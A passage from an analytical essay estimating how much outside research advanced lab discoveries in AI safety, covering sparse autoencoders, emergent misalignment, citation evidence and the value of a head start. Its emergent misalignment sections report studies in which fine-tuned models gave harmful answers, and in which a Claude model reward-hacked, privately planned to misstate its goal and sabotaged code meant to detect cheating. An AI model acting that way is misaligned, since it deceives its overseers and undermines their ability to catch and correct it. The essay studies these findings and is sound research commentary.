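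If Cunningham and colleagues had never published, the public would have seen a convincing demonstration of sparse autoencoders about three weeks later. This is the shortest lead time of the cases so far, and the most reliable, because it is based on the date of a later paper that was actually published.

The delay would have been longer for the evidence on models with several layers. Anthropic had only preliminary results on larger models in October 2023, and it did not publish a full study of one, the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, until the following May. Eight months is an upper limit, because other people would have tried the method on such models in the meantime. Anthropic's October paper appeared with comments from Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher who had already repeated its main results on an open one-layer model and released his code. Somebody would probably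 have moved on to an open model with more layers within a month or two.

Removing the interim report as well makes a bigger difference. In a review a year later, one of its authors estimated that it had "probably" saved research on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months. People usually have reason to be generous about their own work, so such a low estimate is credible. For Anthropic, a delay of about four months seems right. Without a worked example, the team might have spent longer on the classic methods, or on designing models without superposition, an approach it eventually judged unworkable. But it had listed dictionary learning among its options before the interim report, and Bricken had studied a related kind of autoencoder in 2022, so a delay of more than six months is hard to believe.

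Without Anthropic's 2022 work, neither paper would have appeared when it did. Academics had the mathematics, and Yun and colleagues had applied it to transformers, but Anthropic's account of superposition led people to look for more features than neurons.

### What the outsiders added

The outside team's lead of a few weeks was the smaller part of its contribution. Conjecture's original code was proprietary, so the outside researchers who replicated the interim report in June 2023 published their own. Cunningham and colleagues also released the code for their experiments. Training one of their autoencoders took less than an hour on a single GPU, so students could use the method. Other researchers would have got usable code from Nanda in October anyway, so the code's lead was also short, but having two sets of code and two independent checks was still better than having one of each.

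The nearly simultaneous results were useful evidence for the method. The two teams trained different versions of the autoencoder on different parts of different models, and both found interpretable features. Readers could be more confident in the method than if only Anthropic had reported results, from a private model.

The project's most important contribution may have been its researchers. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author, had come through MATS, and by August 2024 he was writing with Anthropic's interpretability team in its *Circuits Updates*. That April, Anthropic (2024) had estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team, so five trained researchers would be a tenth of the field. Some of them might have entered it without this project, but matching a lab's result at about the same time is good evidence of their ability.

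### What researchers think of the method now

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues considered scaling sparse autoencoders to the largest models one of the most important questions ahead. Doubts grew as people tried to do this. After Anthropic's 2024 study, a member of the outside team estimated that fewer than 10% of the activations of its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature fitted that label (*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*). He also doubted that the method could find a particular feature chosen in advance.

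In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* raised a more basic criticism. It compared autoencoders for trained models with autoencoders for models with random parameters, and found that the usual measures of quality were broadly similar. A random model has learned nothing, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had worried in 2023 that their features might reflect only the training text, so they tested whether changing a feature changed the model's output. The criticism is more serious for Cunningham and colleagues, who based their main comparison on automated scores, though they also ran experiments that edited the model.

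Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Anthropic continued to develop the approach, publishing notes on improving dictionary learning in January 2025 and one in February on using crosscoders, a related tool, to compare models.

Outside the labs, the method remains popular. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still presents it as a scalable way to break a model's activity into interpretable features. Other researchers are trying to repair it, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), which also cites a 2025 paper arguing that transcoders are easier to interpret. Transcoders imitate what a layer does to its input, whereas autoencoders reconstruct the activity at one point. *Sparse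 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work on removing knowledge from models and filtering training data, as well as a theoretical study of the method's limits.

Sparse autoencoders have therefore become a standard research tool, but they are not clearly the best tool for any safety task. Getting them a few months early mattered less than it seemed to in 2023, when some researchers hoped they would provide a complete list of a model's features that could rule out dangerous behavior.

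### Why the tie may be unusual

Anthropic had publicly described the problem a year before either paper and suggested dictionary learning as a possible solution. Anyone who read its work could see that the problem mattered and what to try first, and Clancy expects the most redundancy in that situation. GCG is the most similar of the other cases, because Google DeepMind had publicly described the gap a month earlier, but it had not said what kind of search would fill it. No lab had publicly set out the CoinRun experiment as a problem to solve, and the labs took much longer to publish anything similar.

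Both sides could also afford to run the experiment. The outside team could use open models, which would not have been good enough for Anthropic's attribution study.

Also, outsiders can see a tie only if the lab publishes. Anthropic's interpretability team released informal notes on unfinished work as well as papers, so anyone can follow its progress month by month. If the team had kept its work private, the public record would include an outside paper from September 2023 and nothing from a lab, and the outside team's lead would look much longer than it was.

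## Emergent misalignment

Both sparse autoencoder teams took their problem from Anthropic's published work. Nobody had published anything comparable about emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior in a model after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on a narrow set of bad examples. A team outside the labs found it by accident in November 2024, in an OpenAI model. Similar behavior later appeared in models OpenAI and Anthropic had built for their own use, so the labs would have had chances to find it themselves, though it is harder to judge whether anyone there would have recognized it.

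### An accident in a study of self-knowledge

Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit Truthful AI, described the discovery in a podcast interview with Filan (2025). His team was testing whether language models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning. For one test, it trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model could then report that it sometimes did so. The team also asked the model to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and its rating was well below the original GPT-4o's.

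Jan Betley, a member of the team, wondered whether a model that merely wrote bad code was misaligned. He asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and some of its answers were lists of Nazis. Evans was skeptical at first, because heavy training on a narrow task can leave a model incoherent on everything else, and some of an incoherent model's answers will be appalling by chance. The team compared the model with many others before accepting the result.

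### The experiment and its controls

The team released a preprint in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave an expanded account in *Nature* the following January.

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer contained a security vulnerability and no warning about it. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The team then asked it eight open-ended questions many times each, and used an ordinary copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and filter out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. For example, one answer suggested hiring a hitman to a user who complained about her husband.

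To find out what in the data caused this, the team trained other copies of GPT-4o on altered versions.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20% |
| Secure code for almost identical requests | 1–2% at most |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a class | Mostly disappeared |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Very few |

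The third row led the team to its main hypothesis, that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Giving flawed code to a trusting beginner is malicious, but giving the same code to a student who asked for flawed code is not.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after the preprint. It also depended on the questions. Filan understood that the team had chosen the eight main questions because they brought out the effect, and that the rate was 6% on a larger set fixed in advance.

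The *Nature* article added several experiments. In one, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences favored numbers such as 666, and the fine-tuned model was again misaligned, especially when the questions resembled the training data. The team also found the effect in a model that had never been trained to act as an assistant, so it can't be just a side effect of how companies train their chatbots to behave.

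### Whether anyone had expected it

Surprising results often seem predictable in hindsight. To guard against this, Evans's team surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, before releasing the paper, without revealing what it had found. Evans told Filan that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview, he called it a little survey and added that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. He gave no figures in either account, so the survey is only modest evidence. Better evidence is that OpenAI's researchers called the result surprising, even though they would have looked good if they had expected it.

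The work of Clancy and Lemley suggests that few other researchers would have been close to making an accidental discovery like this one. But Evans didn't think the effect was hard to find. He told Filan that the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, might already have shown it, in which case OpenAI could have published the result well before his team did.

### What the labs supplied

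Outsiders could not have made this discovery when they did without the labs' help. OpenAI sells a service that lets customers fine-tune its models without seeing inside them, and it gave Betley's team computing credits. The coding requests came from Anthropic's 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when they see a specific trigger. In the *Nature* article, Betley's team thanked that study's first author, Evan Hubinger, two of his colleagues and an audience at Anthropic for discussions and feedback.

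Open models would have been a poor substitute in 2024, because training on insecure code had a much weaker effect on the ones the team tried. Researchers have since written training data that works better on open models, but someone who had started with an open model and the insecure code might have seen a few strange answers and blamed them on the fine-tuning.

If OpenAI had not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-4o, the outside team would probably have missed the effect, or found it later and in a weaker form. This doesn't show that OpenAI would have found it. The company had the same model and more freedom to experiment on it, but as far as anyone has reported, it did not train GPT-4o on insecure code and then ask it questions unrelated to code.

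### OpenAI's study of the mechanism

OpenAI published its follow-up in June 2025, four months after the preprint. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit Betley's team with the discovery and write that their work builds directly on it. They also took their 44 main test questions from Betley's team, though they graded the answers more strictly.

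They reproduced the effect with insecure code, then generated wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong ones. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This also produced broad misalignment, and the model sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the team inferred that the model already had something like a malicious character that training could bring out.

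The team looked for this character by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal activity. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. Ten of these features affected misalignment the most. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

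Evans had offered a similar explanation, as an intuition, in his interview with Filan earlier that month. He suggested that the easiest way for a model to make malicious code more likely is to make its assistant character more malicious, and that this change carries over to other topics. His team couldn't check this inside GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internals. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since found a similar pattern in several other models, where fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and empathetic language.

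The OpenAI study also produced two results that a developer could use. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed the misalignment test.

OpenAI probably added little by reproducing the effect, because outsiders were doing so too. Evans had already reported it in GPT-4.1 and in reasoning models in an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Wang and colleagues also describe several concurrent papers, one of which produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI's distinctive contribution was its analysis of GPT-4o's internal activity.

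### Anthropic's realistic version

Betley's team had deliberately filled its training data with bad examples, which a careful developer would try to remove. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic investigated whether misalignment could also arise from training that resembled its own.

As Evans described the design to 80,000 Hours, the researchers trained a Claude model to write code in roughly the way Anthropic normally does, using reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. Some tasks had a loophole that let the model get a high score without doing the work. The model learned to use the loopholes, a form of specification gaming often called reward hacking, and began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that its real goal was reward and planned to tell the user that its goal was to be helpful.

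The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers never trained or instructed the model to deceive anyone. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that when the model worked on a real Anthropic codebase, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage code to make cheating and other misalignment harder to detect. When researchers asked it to build a detector for cheating, the detector was reportedly only 65% as effective as intended. These figures aren't comparable with Betley's 20% because they measure what a model did during a task, not what it wrote in reply to a question.

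Anthropic's remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so that learning to cheat would not make it malicious in general. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique to train Claude.

Evans said that Anthropic "took our original paper" and tried to make it significantly more realistic. He has some interest in saying so, but it is plausible, since Anthropic's alignment researchers had discussed the work with his team. The November study is therefore good evidence that the effect would have occurred in a lab's own training, but much weaker evidence that the lab would have looked for it without the paper.

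### Signs the labs missed

A limited search found no statements by lab staff that they had noticed the effect before February 2025. The labs' later publications suggest that they had overlooked something similar in their own models.

Labs build "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous requests instead of refusing them, to find out how much harm a model could do without safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. They called this a "previously-unknown behavior" and thought helpful-only training had probably caused it. According to Evans, Anthropic's helpful-only models also had some malicious tendencies, which the company had not intended and its staff had not noticed. This became known only in 2026, over a year after the preprint. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a study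 from a fellowship program connected with Anthropic, found emergent misalignment in some existing helpful-only models and found that better training could avoid it.

The labs had a reason to overlook this. People who use a helpful-only model want to know whether it can explain how to build a weapon, and have little reason to ask for its opinion of humanity. Research on removing safeguards through fine-tuning could also miss this, because it usually measured whether a model complied with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most of them, so it would have looked fairly safe on such a test.

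A lab's standard training may also hide the effect. Evans's team mixed a small number of poisonous fish recipes into a large set of normal recipes. The resulting model behaved well unless a question touched on the sea. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Companies train on mostly good data with some bad examples mixed in, so their models might misbehave only on topics that nobody tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, can stay low while particular behaviors change a great deal.

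### Whether they would have recognized it

Other evidence suggests that the labs would have noticed the effect before long. It was much stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, so anyone who fine-tuned the newer model on similar data would have been more likely to see it. Reasoning models sometimes wrote about their bad personas, and a researcher checking whether a model was cheating would have read some of that text. The labs were also working on related problems. In 2024 Anthropic published work on whether models that learn to flatter users go on to tamper with their own rewards, so its researchers already suspected that one kind of misbehavior could lead to another.

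Even so, a researcher can see the evidence without drawing the general conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Without Betley's result, the team might have reported only the narrower, more believable claim that cheating makes models deceptive. They acknowledged that their investigation was fairly straightforward because others had already identified the behavior and supplied questions that revealed it.

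They also tried doing without those questions, using only the training data to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. A lab that routinely made this comparison could therefore have had a warning. But someone would have had to read the list and take the feature seriously, and the team did not know whether the rest of its method would work without the questions.

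### How long the discovery might have waited

If the original GPT-4 could have shown the effect, researchers had about twenty months to find it before Betley did. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, there was a 12% chance that nobody would find it in that time. With a 5% monthly chance, it was 36%. If the effect was only noticeable from GPT-4o onward, which OpenAI released in May 2024, researchers had six months, and even with a 10% monthly chance they would more likely than not have missed it. A monthly chance of 5–10% fits both cases reasonably well and implies an average delay of ten to twenty months.

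The chance of discovery was probably rising during 2025, since the effect was growing stronger and the labs were using more reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where models can learn to cheat. That points to the shorter end of the range. But Anthropic took until 2026 to recognize the problem in the helpful-only models, even though it knew what to look for, which points to the longer end.

The estimate also depends on whether one imagines removing only Betley or his whole group. If he had not asked about dinner parties that November, his group might well have found the effect within a few months, because it often trains models on odd, narrow data and then asks them about something else. The group later discovered by accident that a model trained on outdated bird names could answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Few people outside the group were working in this way.

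Without the group, emergent misalignment would probably have become public eight months to two years later than it did, most likely a little over a year later. Outsiders fine-tuning GPT-4.1 might have found it first. Among the labs, Anthropic was the most likely to find it, probably while studying models that had learned to cheat.

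## What citations by the labs show

OpenAI's researchers wrote that their study of emergent misalignment built directly on the work of Betley's team. Few citations are this informative. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found an average of 25 references per paper in a sample of 13,225 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Many references support a single sentence of background, and a reader can't tell whether the authors learned anything from them.

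### Errors in both directions

A lab that finds something independently will still cite whoever published first. Convention requires it, and leaving out a well-known paper looks careless or dishonest. Anthropic's October 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders cites the outside team's September paper, although Anthropic was already well into its own study when that paper came out. Someone who saw only the dates and the reference list would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed the outsiders.

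Citations also miss cases where a lab uses an outside idea without publishing anything. After the GCG team disclosed its attack, the companies blocked the exploits in its paper, which they could do without writing a paper that cited it. Ideas reach labs through conversations and new employees too, and people may stop citing an idea once it is very familiar.

A bare citation is weak evidence that a lab took an idea from an outside paper. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the lab took the idea from the paper or found it independently. If labs cite the paper 95% of the time when they took the idea and 90% of the time when they didn't, a citation raises the probability that the lab took it from 50% to only 51%. A statement that the paper motivated the lab's project is stronger evidence. If labs write this in half the cases where they took the idea and in 5% of the cases where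 they didn't, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. These rates are invented, but other plausible rates also show that a citation is informative only if a lab that had found the result independently would have been unlikely to write the same thing.

### What authors say about their own references

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed researchers about works they had cited. In early 2018 they emailed about 63,000 corresponding authors with papers published in 2015, and 9,380 completed the survey. Each answered questions about two works cited in their paper, which gave data on 17,154 references in 15 fields.

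The main question was how much a reference had influenced the paper's research choices, on a five-point scale from "very minor" to "very major". A minor influence might have added a sentence to the discussion, a major one shaped a core part of the paper, such as its method, and a very major one motivated the whole project. Excluding self-citations, 54% of references had at most a minor influence, and only 17.6% had a major or very major one.

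The team estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of having had a major influence, compared with 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Even for a famous outside result, a citation alone suggests only about a one-in-six chance that the result shaped a core part of the citing paper.

These figures may not carry over exactly to AI labs. None of the 15 fields was computer science, only about 15% of the people contacted finished the survey, and respondents were recalling decisions from about three years earlier. But the low share of influential references was broadly similar across fields as different as oncology and linguistics, so AI is unlikely to be a complete exception.

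The survey also included an experiment in which the team showed some respondents a paper's citation count before asking them to rate its quality. Seeing the count lowered the ratings of papers in the less-cited half and made no substantial difference to the rest. Respondents also knew the contents of highly cited papers better. Lab researchers may therefore have read an obscure outside paper only superficially, even if they cited it, and later worked out its main idea themselves.

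Earlier studies mostly relied on third parties, who read the text around a citation and judged its purpose. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate the number of empty citations, because authors don't always make an influence visible in their writing. The same problem arises when someone judges from a lab paper's text how much a cited work influenced it.

### Papers, patents and people

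A survey about references can't detect influences that nobody cited. Economists have tried to measure the total effect of university research on companies, cited or not. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015, and separated the effects of university publications, university patents and PhD graduates.

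A simple comparison would be misleading, because a promising technology attracts both universities and companies. The team therefore used changes in federal research budgets that it could predict from the political makeup of the congressional subcommittees that set the budgets. These changes affected how much relevant research universities did, for reasons unrelated to the technology's promise.

| One-standard-deviation increase in | Company patents | Company publications | Company scientists |
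|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant university publications | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |

On average, companies responded to university research when it came with a trained person or a finished invention, and hardly at all when it was only a paper. One possible reason is that research available to every competitor brings little profit. Consistent with this, *First-mover advantage and the private value of public science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2023) found that companies earn little on average from using public science.

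Anthropic's work on training data attribution fits this pattern well, since Toronto researchers brought their method to the company. Emergent misalignment fits poorly, because OpenAI published its follow-up four months after the preprint and, as far as the public record shows, without hiring anyone from Betley's team.

There are two reasons to expect papers to matter more to frontier labs than they did to the average company in the study. First, the study measured how much research companies did, so it could miss the effect of a paper that led a lab to move three people from one safety project to another without changing its total output. Second, the effect varied widely among companies. According to a later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, university publications and company research reinforced each other more strongly in the life sciences and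 among companies near the technological frontier. Frontier labs resemble the companies near the frontier, although the data end before most of the labs existed in their present form.

### Whom industry papers cite

Zhao and colleagues also sorted citations in natural language processing by the type of institution that produced the cited work. Between 2000 and 2022, more than half of the citations in company papers consistently went to academic papers. The academic share grew until 2012 and has been falling since 2013, as deep learning made computing power and large datasets more important. Companies' citations of other companies peaked in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer.

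This is evidence that companies read academic work, but universities publish far more papers, so companies have more academic work to cite. It is weak evidence about safety research, which was a small part of the field during those years.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) grouped about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funding listed in their acknowledgements. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2% more than average. The team calls this figure moderate, and publicly funded and unfunded papers favored their own group even more. These results are milder than the paper's full title, which describes industry-funded work as having "greater insularity".

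Funding is also an imperfect guide to what labs do. A university paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, and many lab papers never appear at a conference. The database lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and its data stop in 2022, so neither study covers the lab papers on sparse autoencoders or emergent misalignment. A search found no study of whose work the labs' safety papers cite.

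The study closest to this subject is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the paper and its citations.

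Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. In generative AI research overall, only Google DeepMind had more citations than every university. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, but the universities had published more than twice as many papers.

The citations the labs received show that other researchers pay close attention to their safety papers, but not whose work the labs relied on. A lab could receive thousands of citations for a paper that scaled up an academic idea. Strauss and colleagues write in a footnote that the counts don't account for originality and that academia often establishes the concepts that companies later refine.

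The sample also leaves out much of the outside work in the five cases. It includes Carnegie Mellon, where most of the GCG team worked, but not the University of Toronto or nonprofits such as Truthful AI and EleutherAI. Its search terms, such as "language model", would probably have missed an experiment on a video game. The concentration of safety research in three companies may be real, but this count exaggerates it by leaving out some of the outsiders most likely to compete with them.

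### Safety work that stays inside the labs

A lab's reference lists cover only the work it publishes. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS training program, collects what current and former lab employees have said about unpublished work.

Accounts from OpenAI seem to conflict on how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of the safety work he saw there goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Gao also said he might be better than most at ignoring pushback, and Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew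 attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required several staff members to approve them. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers, asked roughly two years apart, described a more open policy. Both said that some research went unpublished, and one gave the effort of writing a paper as a reason. The other said that Anthropic published safety research even when doing so hurt the company commercially.

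Ordinary reasons like this probably account for much of the missing work, as the post's author acknowledges. But companies also have a commercial reason to hold research back. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) used data on 800,000 company publications and found that companies produced less research when rivals used it in their inventions.

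These practices affect the five cases differently:

- A lab has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak private, and even the post's author, who wants more openness, thinks labs should not release successful attacks on powerful public models. The labs' silence about GCG-like methods before July 2023 is therefore weak evidence that they had none.
- Emergent misalignment is a problem that arrived without a solution. If OpenAI's staff had noticed it in 2024, they might have found it hard to publish, although nothing suggests that they had noticed.
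- A six-month embargo would make a lab look slower than it was. The reported policy came too late to affect DeepMind's 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, but it makes dates from 2025 onwards harder to interpret.

Even published work is easy to miss. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a public database, so they had to collect the papers from the company's website. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke estimated each lab's share of safety research from the titles on its main publication pages, and reported a steady decline at Anthropic. A reader replied that the count had left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate site. An automated study of whom the labs cite could easily leave out such work too.

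### A scale for reading a citation

How the lab's paper uses the outside work matters most. The levels below run from least to most informative, each with the nearest answer from the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues. The matches are approximate because Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors what had influenced them, while the scale relies on what authors wrote.

| Use of the outside work | Nearest survey answer | What the lab would have lost without it |
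|---|---|---|
| Background mention | Very minor or minor | A sentence or two |
| Baseline, an existing method to compare against | Moderate | A comparison, which another method could often supply |
| Adopted definition | Major | A way of framing the problem |
| Reused code, data or method | Major | The time needed to build a substitute |
| Stated motivation | Very major | Possibly the whole project |

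The order is not strict, because reusing a short program saves an afternoon of work, while a good definition can determine which experiments a team thinks of running. A paper can also use the same work in several ways, and then the highest level is the most informative.

If a lab calls an outside paper concurrent or parallel, it is claiming to have done its own work independently, and the scale doesn't apply. Labs benefit from this claim, so it needs dated evidence, such as an earlier progress report. Acknowledgements can also help, because they often record conversations that the reference list leaves out, such as those between the two sparse autoencoder teams.

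The scale measures how much a lab used an outside result, not how hard the result would have been to replace. A lab will use the best public tool even if its own staff could have built a similar one in a month.

### Five lab papers on the scale

| Lab paper | What it does with outside work | Highest level | Evidence that the lab relied on the outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, June 2023 (Google DeepMind) | Tests existing attacks, including ARCA | Baseline | None for GCG, which came later |
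| Shah and colleagues, 2022 (DeepMind) | Repeats the CoinRun experiment and broadens the definition | Adopted definition | Strong |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 (Anthropic) | Uses the influence formula, EK-FAC and a test of accuracy | Reused method | Very strong |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 (Anthropic) | Calls the September paper parallel and credits the interim report for its focus on autoencoders | Reused method, for the interim report only | Weak for the September paper, moderate for the interim report |
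| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (OpenAI) | Builds directly on the discovery and reuses its test questions | Stated motivation | Very strong |

In the jailbreak case, the informative citation is in the outside work, where the GCG paper cites Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization almost certainly depended on outside work, but its reference list doesn't show that the outside team had taken the term from DeepMind.

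Anthropic's attribution study could not have existed in its published form without the academic methods it cites. But several of those citations are to earlier work by the study's own core authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues excluded self-citations because researchers rate their own papers much more favorably than other people's. The self-citations in Anthropic's study raise a different problem, because they show what Grosse and Bae brought with them but not whether anyone at Anthropic would have picked up the same papers from the literature.

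For sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's description of the September paper as parallel work is credible because Anthropic's May 2023 update supports it. It is harder to judge how much the interim report influenced Anthropic, because the two teams were already in contact and the report may have mattered less than their conversations.

OpenAI's citation of Betley's team is the clearest of the five. The company had little to gain by exaggerating its debt to outsiders who had found a flaw in its model, so its account of where the project came from is probably accurate. But the citation doesn't show whether OpenAI would otherwise have found the effect three months later or three years later.

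## What a head start is worth

A simple formula turns an estimated lead time into a value:

value of a head start = expected lead time × benefit per month of having the result

Owen Cotton-Barratt explained how to value a head start in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Solving a research problem usually produces a benefit that lasts as long as people use the answer, so the first group to find it deserves credit only for the benefit that arrives before someone else would have found it. An exception is a problem whose answer has only one use, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.

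The formula separates an idea's importance from the contribution of whoever had it first. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on the Progress Forum, gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery mattered enormously to chemistry, but without Scheele chemists would have waited only about two years longer for it. The post contrasts Scheele with Richard Montague, who used tools from logic to study meaning in language, and suggests that linguists would have had to wait a long time for those tools without him. Montague could therefore have contributed more than Scheele, even though his idea was less important.

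### Why "probably soon anyway" can leave a lot of value

Suppose an outside team publishes a safety result, and we think there is a 50% chance that a lab would otherwise have published it three months later, a 30% chance a year later, and a 20% chance three years later. These numbers are illustrative.

| Wait without the outside team | Probability | Contribution to expected lead time |
|---|---|---|
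| 3 months | 50% | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 30% | 3.6 months |
| 36 months | 20% | 7.2 months |
| Total | 100% | 12.3 months |

The lab would have had an 80% chance of finding the result within a year. But the expected lead time is still more than a year, and over half of it comes from the unlikely three-year delay. An estimate based only on the most likely wait would be about four times too low.

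The long delay also deserves most of the attention in arguments about credit. If new evidence showed that the three-month wait was really one month, the expected lead time would fall by one month. If the evidence shifted half the probability of the three-year wait to the three-month wait, the expected lead time would fall by 3.3 months. So it is more useful to ask whether anyone at a lab was working on the problem than whether a team already working on it would have finished in March or May. When the estimate is a range, such as eight months to two years for emergent misalignment, the value of the head start also depends heavily on the chance that the wait would have been longer than the range allows.

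### When a month matters

The formula assumes every month is worth the same. A more general version multiplies the benefit of having the result in each month by the chance that nobody else would have published it by then, and adds up the products. In the example, that chance is 100% for the first three months, 50% for the next nine and 20% for the following 24. If the benefit is equal each month, the total is 3 + 4.5 + 4.8 = 12.3 months, the same as before.

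The value of the head start changes if the benefit is uneven over time. If the result concerns a type of model that companies will replace after a year, only the first 7.5 of the 12.3 months count. If nobody can use the result until the second year, only the last 4.8 months count.

A month's head start is worth little when nobody acts on the result, as when Meta released Llama Guard without protection against GCG, and more when a lab changes how it trains its models. Anthropic reportedly uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, so hearing about the underlying problem a month earlier could let it start training new models with the remedy a month sooner.

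A month's head start can be worth most just before a decision that is hard to reverse. Suppose a company will release a product to hundreds of millions of people in six months, and a finding would lead it to fix a flaw that will be much harder to fix after the release. If there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have published the finding by then, that chance determines most of the finding's value. It makes little difference whether the company would otherwise have found the flaw in month seven or month thirty. The same is true when a regulator is about to settle which tests developers must run and won't revise the rule for years.

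The monthly benefit can also be negative. Publishing an attack that nobody can defend against may do more harm than good while developers look for a remedy. If others would soon have published it, the team that published first deserves less blame as well as less praise.

Cotton-Barratt adds a second benefit that the short formula leaves out. When one group solves a problem, others who would have spent money on it can spend that money elsewhere. He suggests discounting this benefit if they would spend the money less well, for instance by counting each freed dollar as 80 cents. He expects the benefit to matter most for problems that someone will solve fairly soon, and he expects it will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

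A head start may save researchers less work than it seems to. According to the Progress Forum post, some of a second team's effort is duplicated and therefore wasted, but a reader replied that a team that has nearly made a discovery can understand and use it almost at once. Anthropic's first study of sparse autoencoders was still useful after the outside paper had appeared, which supports the reader's point.

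### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

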